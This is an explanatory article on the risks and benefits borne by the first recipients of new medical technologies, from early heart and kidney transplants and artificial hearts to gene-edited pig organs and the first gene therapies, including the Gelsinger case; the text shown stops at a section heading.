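# Early adopter risk in new medical and brain technologies

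## What does it mean to go first, and what would count as paying off?

Early adopter risk is the risk people take when they use a medical technology before anyone has measured its main harms and benefits. David Bennett, a 57-year-old handyman from Maryland, took this risk in January 2022, when he agreed to become the first person to receive a heart from a genetically modified pig. He had terminal heart disease and had spent more than six weeks in hospital, and by the end a heart-lung machine was keeping him alive. Several transplant centres had refused him a human heart, and his irregular heartbeat ruled out an artificial pump. *University of Maryland School of Medicine Faculty Scientists and Clinicians Perform Historic* (Kotz, 2022) reports that he consented to an experimental procedure with unknown risks and benefits. The day before surgery, Bennett called it "a shot in the dark" and the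 last choice he had. His son said Bennett knew nobody could guarantee the result (*In a first, U.S. surgeons transplant a pig heart*, Los Angeles Times, 2022).

Bennett lived for two months after the operation. According to Kotz's follow-up, *University of Maryland School of Medicine Faculty Scientists and Clinicians Publish Findings* (2022), he came off the machine within days, worked with a physical therapist and saw his family regularly. Then the new heart's muscle thickened and stiffened, and the heart failed. His surgeons found no sign of rejection at autopsy. They suspected several other causes, including an antibody drug and a dormant pig virus, and said they would change their methods for later patients. They counted the operation an early success because the heart had worked well for weeks in a human body, though that doesn't settle whether it was a success for Bennett.

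Someone has to go first with any new organ, gene therapy or brain implant, and later patients gain from what doctors learn. Here, "early adopter" means anyone who takes up a technology at that stage, whether as a trial participant, patient or customer. For example, *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June 2026 that doctors had treated the first participant in a trial of cellular reprogramming, a technique that aims to rejuvenate ageing cells.

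### How a treatment reaches its first human

Developers normally test a new drug in animals first. They then apply to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the animal results, toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan for the human study. The FDA has 30 days to review the application and can block the trial if it would expose participants to unreasonable risk. If the FDA lets the trial proceed, researchers give the drug to people for the first time in what is called a first-in-human trial.

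US rules divide human testing into three phases, which usually run in order but may overlap (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). The table lists each phase with its usual duration, taken from the FDA's patient guide, *Step 3*.

| Phase | What researchers want to learn | Usual number of people | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the body handles the drug, what side effects appear as the dose rises, and any early sign of effect | 20 to 80 | Several months |
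| 2 | Whether the drug works against a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | The overall balance of benefit and risk, often against existing care, including rarer and later harms | Several hundred to several thousand | 1 to 4 years |

All first-in-human drug trials belong to phase 1, though phase 1 also includes later studies of drugs that people have already taken. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Developing First-in-Human Gene Therapy Clinical Trials* (2020), Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, described early trials as a learning stage. Researchers are still looking for the right dose, timing and accompanying drugs, so a participant may receive a good drug in a way that does not yet work. Kimmelman estimated that about 1 in 70 phase 1 participants receive a drug at a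 dose that the FDA later approves for their condition.

The time between animal studies and first use in people may soon shrink. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) sets out measures for early trials, including a clarification of how much manufacturing data a first application needs. The agency expects this clarification to save companies 6 to 12 months. In September 2026, the FDA (2026) described a pilot programme in which outside research institutions help companies prepare first-in-human applications.

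Surgery and devices follow looser routes. No US agency approves operations themselves, and surgeons have mostly improved their techniques patient by patient, with few randomised trials. Makers of implants typically run a small feasibility study and then a larger one, and they can seldom begin with healthy people. *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?* (van Kempen, de Vries and colleagues, 2025), a review of the ethical literature, gives one reason: a level of electrical stimulation that is safe in a healthy person may not treat a patient's symptoms.

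The FDA let Bennett's surgeons operate outside a trial under its "expanded access" or compassionate use provision, which applies when an experimental product is the only option for someone with a serious or life-threatening condition. The agency relied on animal data, including survival times beyond nine months. A single case like this can teach doctors a lot about one patient's body, but it has no comparison group. The first person to take an approved drug for a new condition may also do so outside any study, because the rules for investigational drugs, as recorded in the eCFR, do not cover a doctor's use of an approved drug for an unapproved purpose in ordinary practice.

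### Four kinds of early adopter

Healthy volunteers take part in many first drug trials, usually for pay. Van Kempen and colleagues collected 181 reasons for and against including various groups in such trials, from 80 publications. The reasons for using healthy volunteers include faster recruitment, data unaffected by other illnesses and medicines, and sparing patients doses too low to help them. The most common objection, raised in 15 publications, is disproportionate risk, and 12 point out that the volunteers get no health benefit to make up for it. A healthy person can expect to stay well without the drug, so a trial can harm their health but has almost no room to improve it. A few publications add that money may tempt volunteers to hide facts about their health.

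Patients without alternatives, such as Bennett, are in nearly the opposite position. They have little to lose, which is the usual argument for letting them go first, but they may also benefit less, because a new treatment tends to work less well in a body with late-stage disease.

A third group consists of patients with serious but not fatal conditions. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed in a diving accident, joined a trial of a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine. Neurotech Network's *Brain Interfaces*, a patient organisation's collection of such stories, describes the four-hour operation to place electrodes in his brain and the day he watched his hand open and close in response to his thoughts. He could use the system only in the laboratory. Unlike Bennett, Burkhart was not dying, so he was risking more years of life and could have waited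 for a better device.

Some people go first by paying for access, and they need not be urgently ill. *More than one and less than many* (Birko and Zawati, 2026) describes clinics that sell unapproved cell and gene interventions to desperate patients. It also cites a 2024 Utah law that lets health workers perform stem cell therapies without FDA approval if they give the patient written notice. Nevada passed a similar law in 2023, and neither law is limited to the terminally ill. Companies can also charge trial participants, under stricter conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required a company that wanted to do so to show evidence that its drug could offer a significant advantage over available products, and that the trial's data would be essential to approval. A clinic outside a trial has no study to report, so its customers may take the risk of going first without anyone learning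 from it.

### What a first recipient can gain

Bioethicist Nancy King's *Defining and Describing Benefit Appropriately in Clinical Trials* (2000) provides the standard way to classify the benefits of joining a trial. Direct benefit comes from the treatment being tested. Collateral benefit comes from being in the study, whatever the treatment does, and includes closer monitoring, free tests, attention and, on most readings, pay. Aspirational benefit goes to society, science and future patients.

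In her later teaching slides, *Risks of Harm & Potential Benefits in Research*, King asks of any claim of direct benefit what the benefit is, how large it is, how long it lasts and how likely it is. A shrinking tumour or a higher cell count is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for something the patient cares about. Living longer or breathing more easily is a clinical endpoint, which the patient can notice. Of the 321 consent forms for gene-transfer studies that her project examined, 207 offered only surrogate endpoints, so a participant in one of those studies could receive the benefit described on the form and feel no better.

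Collateral benefit is real and sometimes large. Jan Scheuermann, paralysed from the neck down, used a brain implant to feed herself chocolate with a robotic arm. After surgeons removed the implant because of a possible infection, she told Neurotech Network that she would miss both the technology and the purpose that participating had given her. King notes that extra tests and attention comfort some people but burden others.

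King thinks such gains should not count when judging whether a trial's risks are worth taking, for two reasons given in *Placebo in Surgical Research*. Better care inside trials may weaken the pressure to improve ordinary care, and investigators, who control these extras, could use them to manipulate vulnerable patients into joining. *Placebo in Surgical Research* agrees, but holds that participants should still receive whatever extras a study generates. The MRCT Center's *Benefits that Offset Research Risks and Burdens are Qualitatively Different* (2025) similarly argues that payments and access to medicines differ in kind from the direct benefits that justify risk.

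Those arguments concern what an ethics committee should weigh. A participant who leaves a trial with a useful sum of money has gained something, whatever the committee thought. But a company could pay the same fee to people testing a worthless drug, so the fee is no evidence of whether the technology was worth taking early. Direct benefit is the better test, and collateral gains such as payment should be counted separately.

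Hope is harder to classify. Cancer patients in *Association of Perceived Benefit or Burden of Research Participation With Participants' Withdrawal* ranked hoping for a cure, helping future patients and actively treating their disease among their top benefits. The paper expresses doubt that King's categories capture all of this. Some of the hope may rest on the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a study is designed around the participant's own care.

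### Better off than what?

Going first pays off, as defined here, if the person does better than they would have without treatment and better than they would have by waiting for a later, better-understood version. The second comparison is needed because a treatment can be better than none and still be a poor choice when it first appears, if the patient could safely have waited for the next version.

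The value of going first depends on the patient, as spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle control, shows. Without treatment, infants with type 1, the most severe form, never sit up, and most die before their second birthday. In the first trial of the gene therapy Zolgensma, 15 of these infants received a single dose. Two years later all were alive without permanent ventilation, and 11 of the 12 on the higher dose could sit unaided for more than five seconds. Later studies found that infants treated before symptoms appear do better still, but the infants in the first trial could not have waited for those results. A person with type 3, who can walk but may lose the ability over time, can choose whether to act now or wait.

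Bennett's case is less clear. He was near death, and two months off the machine, with his family around him, was probably more than he would otherwise have had. Robert Montgomery, a transplant surgeon and heart transplant recipient, told Medical Xpress (2022) that keeping him alive so long was "an incredible feat". Bennett had nothing to gain by waiting. The second person to receive a pig heart, 20 months later, lived for 40 days.

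Going first pays off if it turns out well, but whether it was a good bet depends on what the person could have known beforehand. A sensible decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out well, so one patient's outcome is weak evidence about whether the bet was good.

### Why famous cases mislead

Most people know early adopters through a few famous cases, which are a skewed sample. In an invented example, 100 people go first with various treatments. Five recover spectacularly, five die in ways that lead to investigations, and 90 notice little except side effects. If newspapers cover only the first two groups, readers will think that going first leads to either a spectacular recovery or death, with equal odds, when most of the 100 had neither.

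Several filters affect which outcomes become widely known. Hospitals publicise their own firsts, as Bennett's did when it announced a "successful" transplant three days after surgery. Patient groups collect inspiring stories, and King warns that the scientific literature emphasises positive results. Scandals draw attention to bad outcomes instead. Jesse Gelsinger, who died at 18 in a gene therapy trial in 1999, became a standard case in research ethics, but few people could name anyone else in that study. Some deaths go undisclosed, at least for a time. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that a Shanghai medical school was investigating the death of a young girl in a gene-editing trial. Her death had not been made public when it happened. Nobody knows how many similar cases never come to light, so even a careful list of known outcomes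 may be too favourable.

Even a complete list would not show what would have happened to the same people without the treatment. Doctors have to estimate that from other patients, and the estimate can be wrong. When researchers gave valproic acid to young children with spinal muscular atrophy, some improved, apparently because the disease varies from child to child rather than because of the drug. Survival in the disease also rose markedly between the 1980s and the 1990s without any drug, through better breathing support, nutrition and physical therapy, so an ineffective new treatment from those years would have looked good compared with older records.

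Researchers can estimate what would have happened without treatment by using natural-history studies, which follow untreated patients over time, and control groups, which are usually added only after the first trial. The Zolgensma result was convincing with just 15 infants because untreated type 1 spinal muscular atrophy is so consistently severe. When patients vary more, or the expected benefit is modest, the first few recipients may never find out whether the treatment helped them.

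## What happened to the first people to receive transplanted and artificial organs?

Most of the first kidney transplants failed because the recipient's immune system destroyed the organ, a process called rejection. Immune cells recognise foreign tissue by proteins on the surface of its cells and attack it, either directly or with antibodies. In the early 1950s, surgeons in Paris and Boston gave kidneys to people who were dying of kidney failure. They had no good way to prevent rejection, and most of the kidneys stopped working within days or weeks.

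Identical twins were the exception. They have the same genes, so their cells carry the same surface proteins and one twin's immune system tolerates the other's organs. In December 1954, surgeons in Boston moved a kidney from Ronald Herrick to his identical twin, Richard, who was 23 and close to death. They had first tried a small skin graft between the brothers to check that Richard's body would accept Ronald's tissue. Richard lived for eight more years, married a nurse he had met in hospital and had two children, before his original disease destroyed the new kidney. Without the transplant he would probably have died within months, because long-term dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, did not become available until 1960. Ronald, who took the risk of surgery for no medical benefit, lived to 79.

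Most patients have no identical twin. For them, surgeons in Boston tried to disable the immune system with whole-body X-rays, but only one of 12 recipients survived long term. His kidney came from a non-identical twin, a close but imperfect match. In the 1950s, a kidney recipient's odds depended almost entirely on who the donor was. From 1962, the drug azathioprine, which weakens the immune response, allowed some kidneys from unrelated donors to work for more than a year.

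### The first human hearts

By the mid-1960s, a kidney patient whose transplant failed could sometimes go back to dialysis, but heart patients had no such fallback. The first person to receive a heart transplant received a chimpanzee's heart, in Mississippi in 1964. According to *50 Years of Heart Transplantation* (2018), a history by a Swiss transplant surgeon, the heart worked for only a couple of hours.

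On December 3, 1967, Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart, in Cape Town. The recipient, Louis Washkansky, was in his fifties and had diabetes and severe heart failure. Barnard's team needed three attempts to get him off the heart-lung machine. The new heart worked, but he died of pneumonia 18 days later because the drugs that held off rejection had also weakened his defences against infection. *50 Years of Heart Transplantation* explains that surgeons today would refuse to operate on such a patient, because he had very high blood pressure in the arteries of his lungs, which a new heart struggles to pump against.

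Barnard later compared his patient's choice to that of a man whom a lion has chased to a river full of crocodiles. The man will jump in, though he would never do so without the lion. The comparison is fair, since Washkansky had only days or weeks left to live. For the same reason, he may have lived no longer with the new heart than he would have with the old one.

Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, did much better than the first, living for 19 months and staying fairly active, according to Medical Xpress' summary of the anniversary issue of *The Journal of Heart and Lung Transplantation* (2017). Barnard's fifth and sixth patients lived for 12 and 23 years.

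Surgeons elsewhere rushed to follow. According to Medical Xpress, 50 teams performed 150 heart transplants in 1968 and 1969. That is an average of three per team, so a typical patient was among the surgeon's first few heart transplants. Results were poor almost everywhere, and by 1970 most hospitals had stopped. Doctors came to call this an unofficial moratorium. No regulator ordered it, and nobody had set a stopping rule in advance, so each hospital decided for itself when the deaths were reason enough to stop. A few teams carried on, chiefly Barnard's in Cape Town, Norman Shumway's at Stanford and Richard Lower's in Virginia.

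### How many of the first 100 recipients survived a year?

Published figures differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. TIME's *Medicine* column counted 93 heart recipients at the first anniversary of Washkansky's operation, and almost exactly half were still alive. But some of the survivors had received their hearts very recently, and none had yet had the chance to survive a year, since the longest survivor had lived for 11 months.

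Some accounts say that 71 of the first 100 recipients died within those same twelve months, which contradicts TIME's count. If about 46 of 93 patients had died by the anniversary, the total would have reached only 53 even if the next seven had died immediately. The figure of 71 probably comes from a later count, which may include patients who, like Blaiberg, died more than a year after their transplants.

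Surgeons' retrospective accounts give the bleakest numbers. *50 Years of Heart Transplantation* cites a review in which only 3 of 19 patients survived for 30 days, but those 19 can't have been typical if half of the 93 were alive in December 1968. Copeland (2019), a surgeon who trained at Stanford, writes in the memoir *Cardiac Replacement in Our Lifetime* that 100 consecutive heart transplants failed worldwide. That is an exaggeration, because Emmanuel Vitria, who received a heart in Marseille in November 1968, lived until 1987.

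Stanford measured one-year survival by following each patient for a year from the day of the operation, and 22% of its 1968 patients survived. The count of 71 deaths suggests that the worldwide rate was close to that.

### Why later heart patients lived longer

Surgeons at Stanford transplanted hearts into 97 people between 1968 and 1975. Overall, 49% lived for at least a year and 23% for at least five. One-year survival rose from 22% for patients operated on in 1968 to 62% for those operated on in 1974. These yearly figures are rough because, with about a dozen operations a year, a single death changes the rate by about eight percentage points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

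Most of the improvement in heart transplant results came from better control of rejection. In the first years, doctors had to infer rejection from indirect signs, such as a weakening heart, and by then it had often done serious damage. If they gave too little medication, the patient lost the heart, and Copeland recalls that too much invariably led to death from infection. Stanford Medicine's *What happened next* describes how Stanford doctors began in 1972 to examine tiny samples of the transplanted heart for signs of rejection. They could then raise the dose when the patient needed it and lower it afterwards. They also added rabbit antibodies that target the immune cells most responsible for rejection.

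The rise from 22% to 62% overstates how much the treatment improved, because some of it came from choosing healthier patients, who would have lived longer under the old methods too. Copeland reports a 65% one-year survival rate for 18 transplants in 1974 and 1975, and mentions that the team had become better at choosing patients.

Barnard waited for the donor's heart to stop before removing it, which probably damaged the heart. Doctors and courts later accepted brain death as death, so surgeons could take hearts that were still beating, and cold storage let them bring hearts from distant hospitals. The arteries in Blaiberg's transplanted heart had narrowed unusually fast. Surgeons could not have seen this complication in a patient who died after 18 days, and it still limits how long transplanted hearts last.

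Doctors then began giving heart recipients cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses rejection more selectively and that they had already used successfully in kidney patients. After Papworth Hospital in England adopted it in 1982, 80% of the next 45 heart recipients survived for a year, according to Medical Xpress. One-year survival in the United States is now above 90%.

In 1972 the statistician Mitchell Gail pointed out a flaw in the apparent evidence that early heart transplants prolonged life. The evidence was that most patients whom Stanford accepted for surgery but who never received a heart died within about three months. But patients had to survive until a donor was found, so anyone who died in the first few days counted as untreated. This made survival in the untreated group look worse than it should have, and the two groups might have differed even if the operation had done nothing.

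Even so, very few people with such advanced heart failure would have lived for a year without a transplant, so the 22% of 1968 recipients who survived that long probably did so because of their new hearts. Most of the others, who would have died within months anyway, died within weeks or months of major surgery, often in isolation to prevent infection. The odds were better in 1974, but these patients could have benefited only if they had lived long enough to wait.

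### Artificial hearts

A machine could in principle avoid both the donor shortage and rejection. In 1969 the Texas surgeon Denton Cooley put the first total artificial heart into a patient, Haskell Karp, to keep him alive until a donor heart arrived. The device ran for about 64 hours. Karp then received a human heart and died a day and a half later.

Barney Clark was the first person to receive an artificial heart meant to be permanent. He was a 61-year-old retired dentist with severe heart failure. He was too old for a transplant under the rules of the time, and his doctors thought he was close to death. In December 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah replaced his heart with a Jarvik-7, a pair of plastic pumps driven by compressed air.

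Clark lived for 112 days with the artificial heart and never left hospital. Hoses connected him to a compressor too heavy to carry. He had seizures, severe nosebleeds and pneumonia, and surgeons had to operate again when a valve in the device broke. On better days he could stand up and talk with his family. He died when his other organs failed, while the artificial heart was still pumping. He almost certainly lived longer than he would have without it, but much of the extra time was miserable, so his survival time alone makes the benefit look clearer than it was.

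Four more people received the same model as a permanent heart. William Schroeder lived the longest, at 620 days, but strokes left him badly disabled.

The artificial heart was more useful as a temporary device. In August 1985, Copeland's team in Arizona implanted a Jarvik-7 in a 25-year-old man dying of heart muscle disease. Ten days later he received a human heart, and he lived for more than five years. The device had changed little since Clark's operation, but it had less time to cause clots and infections in ten days, and the patient was young enough for a transplant. A Stanford team had done something similar in 1984 with a pump that assists the patient's own heart. That patient spent eight days on the pump and lived for more than 23 years afterward.

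The FDA prohibited total artificial hearts in 1991. Copeland believes that patients died as a result, because his team had to use pumps that suited them less well. But he championed the artificial heart, and nobody assigned his patients to different pumps at random, so his comparison is suggestive at best. The FDA approved a total artificial heart in 2004. Surgeons have since implanted nearly 1,900, and experienced centres report that about 85% of recipients survive for a year.

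### Pig hearts

Surgeons have also tried animal organs, because human donors are scarce. The early attempts, mostly with organs from apes and monkeys, went badly. The best known recipient, a newborn called Baby Fae, lived for about three weeks with a baboon's heart in 1984. Surgeons later turned to pigs, whose organs are a suitable size and whose genes scientists can now edit. The edits remove sugars that human antibodies attack within minutes, and add human genes that limit clotting and immune damage.

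David Bennett, the first recipient, lived for 60 days. His surgeons saw no sign of rejection at autopsy, but *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* (Abdelrehim, Hurst and colleagues, 2026) summarises later analysis that found widespread damage to the lining of the heart's blood vessels, consistent with rejection by antibodies. The pig virus that his surgeons had suspected may have contributed. The antibody drug he received, made from donated human blood, may also have contributed, because some batches bound to cells from the donor pig.

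Lawrence Faucette, a 58-year-old with worsening heart failure, received the second pig heart in September 2023. Doctors had ruled out a human heart and a mechanical pump for him too, but he was healthier than Bennett and could still walk a little. Because of Bennett's case, his doctors tested more carefully for the virus, and they never found it. The heart worked well for about four weeks and then failed quickly, and he died on day 40. Abdelrehim and colleagues think antibodies were the likely cause. The donated plasma his doctors gave him in treatment also turned out to contain antibodies against pig tissue.

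The second patient avoided one of the problems that had harmed the first but still died sooner. Both did far worse than the baboons in earlier experiments, some of which had lived for more than 200 days with gene-edited pig hearts. Bennett had perhaps days to live without the transplant. Faucette's prospects are harder to judge, because he was deteriorating but not yet on a heart-lung machine. He lived for 40 days after the transplant and might have lived at least as long without it.

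In May 2026 the FDA cleared EXPRESS, the first formal trial of pig heart transplants. It will enrol people aged 50 or older who have end-stage heart failure and no remaining treatment options. Abdelrehim and colleagues point out that choosing only such patients is ethically defensible but may hide signs that the treatment works, since very sick people may die however well the new heart works.

### A pig liver

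Surgeons in China gave a pig liver to a 71-year-old man with cirrhosis and a liver cancer that they could not remove. They left his own liver in place, so the pig liver only had to support it. *Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era*, a 2026 review, reports that the pig liver made proteins and showed no early rejection. Surgeons removed it after 38 days because small clots were forming in his blood vessels. He lived for 171 days after the transplant. His own liver kept him alive once the pig liver was gone, but it also makes it impossible to tell how much the pig liver extended his life.

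### Pig kidneys

People with kidney failure can usually turn to dialysis, but it is a poor alternative to a transplant. Most patients are attached to a machine for several hours at a time, three days a week. KEYT, a California television station, puts five-year survival on dialysis at around 40%. About 550,000 Americans are on dialysis. More than 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney, and US surgeons perform fewer than 30,000 kidney transplants a year, according to Kroll (2026), in *Molly Falco marks one year off dialysis with a gene-edited pig kidney*.

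The table covers the six best documented recipients in the United States.

| Recipient and date | Situation before surgery | How long the kidney lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Slayman, March 2024 | Dialysis | 52 days, until his death | Died of heart disease |
| Lisa Pisano, April 2024 | Heart and kidney failure | 47 days | Kidney removed; died in July 2024 |
| Towana Looney, November 2024 | Dialysis | 130 days | Kidney removed after rejection; returned to dialysis |
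| Tim Andrews, January 2025 | Dialysis; expected wait of 5 to 10 years | 271 days | Kidney removed; received a human kidney in January 2026 |
| Bill Stewart, June 2025 | Dialysis; possible wait of up to 7 years | Less than a year | Lost the kidney to rejection |
| Molly Falco, November 2025 | Dialysis; expected wait of 5 to 7 years | More than a year | Kidney still working in November 2026 |

Slayman's kidney began making urine at once, and he came off dialysis. Doctors reversed an episode of rejection in the second week. He died suddenly 52 days after the transplant, and his hospital attributed the death to an unrelated heart condition. However, *The Top 12 Most Impactful Papers in Clinical Transplantation in 2025* describes the causes of death of the first pig heart and pig kidney recipients as not fully clear. It says the two cases "cannot be considered successes from the patient perspective",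 though doctors learned a lot from them. Most dialysis patients live longer than 52 days, so the transplant probably did not extend Slayman's life.

Pisano was much sicker, with both her heart and kidneys failing. She had few other options, because her kidney failure made her ineligible for a mechanical heart pump alone. Surgeons gave her the pump along with the pig kidney, but they later removed the kidney because it received too little blood, Smithsonian magazine reported.

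Looney, who was 53, was healthier. Fortune (2025) credits her case with helping researchers move on to patients who were less ill. She lived without dialysis for more than four months before her body began to reject the kidney, and resumed dialysis after surgeons removed it. United Therapeutics (2024), which produced the organ, described the two earlier pig heart transplants and Pisano's kidney transplant as successful when it announced her operation, although all three recipients had died by then. The company evidently meant that the operations had worked, which is a much lower standard than leaving the patients better off.

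Andrews's case is the best evidence that a recipient can benefit. He was 66, had spent more than two years on dialysis and had had a heart attack. Before the operation he had a 9% chance of receiving a human kidney within five years and a 49% chance of leaving the waiting list because of illness or death, according to eGenesis' *New Record Set with Nine Months Dialysis Independence*. eGenesis made his pig kidney and has an interest in making the wait for a human one look bad, but a long wait is normal for people with his blood type.

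The kidney worked immediately. After about six months Andrews developed an infection, and his doctors reduced the drugs that suppressed his immune system. The kidney's small blood vessels then became damaged and inflamed, and the organ failed, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. Heart surgeons had faced the same choice between rejection and infection in 1968. Andrews spent 82 days back on dialysis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Man receives kidney transplant after surviving 271 days with pig organ*, and then received a human kidney, which worked immediately.

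There is no way to know how much Andrews gained from the pig kidney. The human kidney arrived less than a year later, far sooner than the estimates had suggested, and he might have received it at the same time if he had stayed on dialysis. In that case, he gained about nine months without dialysis but went through two extra operations and an infection. If another year on dialysis would have killed him or made him too ill for surgery, he gained far more.

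He also gave up less than the heart recipients, because he could return to dialysis when the pig kidney failed and could still receive a human one. The main danger was that pig tissue would provoke antibodies that also attack human organs, making it harder to find a match. Mass General Brigham reports no sign of this in him, which is good news for later recipients, though he is only one case.

Stewart, an athletic trainer whose only health problems were high blood pressure and the kidney failure it had caused, went home and returned to work. He too eventually lost his transplanted kidney to rejection, according to KSL's *'I was willing to try anything'*.

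Falco has done best so far. On November 22, 2026 she became the first person to live a year with a working pig kidney. Doctors have admitted her to hospital a handful of times, once after she caught a cold. She told KSL that she still tires easily and gets out of breath on stairs, but feels less sick than she did on dialysis. She can drive and cook for her family again. She hopes the kidney will last until a human one becomes available, and if it doesn't she will go back to dialysis.

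The time a pig kidney kept working rose from weeks in Slayman to more than a year in Falco. Doctors adjusted their methods over that period, but they also chose healthier patients, as Stanford's doctors did in the 1970s. Six patients are too few to separate the two effects. The list is also incomplete, as Fortune notes that Chinese researchers announced a pig kidney transplant but released little information about it. According to *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (Vohnoutka, 2026), NYU Langone Health has performed the first operation in a formal trial called EXPAND, and larger trials begin in January 2027.

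## What happened to the first people to receive gene therapy?

Doctors cannot remove a gene therapy once it has entered a patient's cells, whereas they can remove a failing pig kidney and put the patient back on dialysis. The results of gene therapy have also been more extreme than those of transplantation. It gave working immune systems to infants who would otherwise have died before age two, but it also killed a teenager and several children who could have expected to live many more years.

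### How a virus delivers a gene, and how it can do harm

Most gene therapies add a working copy of a gene to cells that lack one. Viruses are good at getting genetic material into cells, so researchers replace a virus's own genes with the therapeutic gene, which also stops the virus from multiplying. The modified virus is called a viral vector. Its protein shell, or capsid, attaches to molecules on a cell's surface, and the cell takes the vector in. The new gene then reaches the nucleus, and the cell starts making the missing protein.

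Retroviruses used in gene therapy insert the new gene into the cell's chromosomes, so all of the cell's descendants inherit it. Doctors usually add these viruses to blood or marrow cells in a laboratory and then return the cells to the patient. Adeno-associated virus (AAV) mostly leaves the gene as a separate piece of DNA inside the nucleus, and doctors infuse the virus directly into the body. Adenovirus, which can cause colds and is unrelated to AAV despite the similar name, provokes a stronger immune response.

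The immune response to the vector is one of the main dangers, because it can also damage the lungs, heart, liver or kidneys. In one form, thrombotic microangiopathy, clots block small blood vessels throughout the body. The second danger is that a large dose can injure organs that absorb a lot of the vector, especially the liver. The third is cancer, which can start if the vector's DNA lands near a gene that controls cell growth and switches it on. A cell inserts AAV's DNA into its own genome in less than 1% of cases, according to Joy Xiang, a biomedical scientist at the University of California, Riverside, who spoke to Cara (2026) for *After 2 Deaths and Reports of Brain Tumors*. She said the immune and cancer risks both rise with the dose. Immune reactions usually appear within days, but tumours can take years.

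A first recipient may also lose the chance of a second treatment. The body makes antibodies against the vector, and these can block a later dose, even of an improved version.

### Ashanti DeSilva

In September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the first approved gene therapy to four-year-old Ashanti DeSilva. She had inherited a lack of adenosine deaminase, an enzyme that immune cells need to survive. The doctors took immune cells from her blood, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells to her body. They repeated this 11 times over about two years.

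DeSilva's immune system improved, and more than ten years later about a fifth of the relevant cells still carried the new gene. But she received injections of the enzyme both before and after the gene therapy, so nobody can tell how much the therapy helped. A second girl, Cynthia Cutshall, had the same treatment and kept far fewer corrected cells, yet she also grew up while receiving the injections. The enzyme probably accounts for much of the benefit in both girls. DeSilva took a fairly modest risk, because she never had to give up a treatment that worked.

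### Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger had ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, which stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. Only about half of children with the severe form reach the age of five without a liver transplant. Gelsinger's form was mild because some of his cells had a normal gene. He fell into a coma in December 1998 and needed a ventilator, but he recovered, and by 1999 diet and drugs generally controlled the disease.

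Gelsinger joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used an adenovirus to carry the OTC gene. Steinbrook explains in *The Gelsinger Case* that the researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns. They switched to adults with mild disease, partly because adults could consent for themselves and partly because side effects would be hard to recognise in a dying infant, so the people taking the risk had the least to gain. The trial tested safety, and the researchers did not expect participants to benefit. Gelsinger knew this, and his father said he was doing it for other people.

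The trial had six dose levels, with three or four people at each. The highest dose, 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, was 300 times the lowest. Gelsinger was the 18th participant and the second to receive the highest dose. The first had suffered nothing life-threatening. On September 13, 1999, doctors infused about 38 trillion particles into the artery supplying Gelsinger's liver. He became confused and jaundiced about 18 hours later. His blood clotted abnormally, his lungs and other organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the infusion.

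An immune reaction to the virus used to deliver the gene killed Jesse Gelsinger. Much of the virus had spread beyond his liver into his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow. Inspectors from the FDA and other agencies then found that the trial should probably have stopped before he was treated, and that he should not have taken part that day.

His liver was not working well enough on the day of the infusion to meet the trial's entry requirements. His ammonia level had been acceptable when he enrolled three months earlier, and the researchers relied on that result. They had also agreed to tighten the rules to exclude more people at risk of liver damage, but had not done so.

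Some earlier participants had suffered liver toxicity severe enough that the trial's own rules required a pause, but the researchers neither paused it nor immediately told the FDA. After the death, the university's magazine, The Penn Gazette, reported in *Researchers Seek Answers After Gene-Therapy Patient Dies* that none of the 17 earlier participants had developed serious side effects.

The researchers also failed to tell the FDA promptly that some monkeys given higher doses had developed clotting problems and liver failure and died. The consent form mentioned that liver inflammation could become life-threatening, but it left out the monkey deaths and the other participants' serious side effects. The monkeys that died had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose, and monkeys given his dose had only minor liver toxicity. The animal results alone would not have predicted his death, though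 he could have learned from them what kind of failure was possible. The toxicity in earlier participants was the more important warning, because acting on it would have paused the trial before he received a dose.

James Wilson, who led the gene therapy institute, had a financial interest in the result. He had founded Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. He and his immediate family owned 30% of it, the university owned 3.2%, and Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee reviewed the conflict in 1995 and allowed it on condition that Wilson give up his voting rights and stay off the company's scientific advisory board. The consent form had one sentence about these interests and gave no amounts. In 2000, another company agreed to buy Genovo in a deal that gave Wilson stock then worth about $13.5 million, though the stock later fell sharply.

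Wilson maintained that money had played no part in clinical decisions. In 2005, the university and a participating hospital each paid just over $500,000 to settle the government's allegations, which they did not accept. Wilson also agreed to restrictions on his research with people until 2010.

Ten years after Gelsinger's death, Wilson apologized publicly in Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), saying he would not have gone ahead if he had known what he had since learned. He said the simplicity of the idea had drawn researchers in. Based on animal studies, his team had expected some liver toxicity and thought they could manage it. He also admitted that the protocol had not made clear when a participant's ammonia level had to be acceptable. However, the explanation he preferred was one that nobody could have foreseen. He suspected that Gelsinger had once caught a similar virus and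 that his old antibodies had made the reaction worse, but no blood samples from before the treatment remained to test this. Wilson advised scientists not to test their own inventions on people, and to ask beforehand whether the worst possible outcome would be acceptable.

Gelsinger's death was the first that doctors directly attributed to gene therapy, but other participants had died in earlier trials. When the NIH and FDA reminded researchers to report harmful events, they submitted nearly 700 reports, including some about deaths before his. In a trial with terminally ill cancer patients, three of the first six participants had died. Their illness, rather than the treatment, may have killed them, which shows why the Pennsylvania team worried about testing safety in dying patients. More than 4,000 people had taken part in gene therapy studies by February 2000, and none had clearly been cured.

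### Cures and cancers
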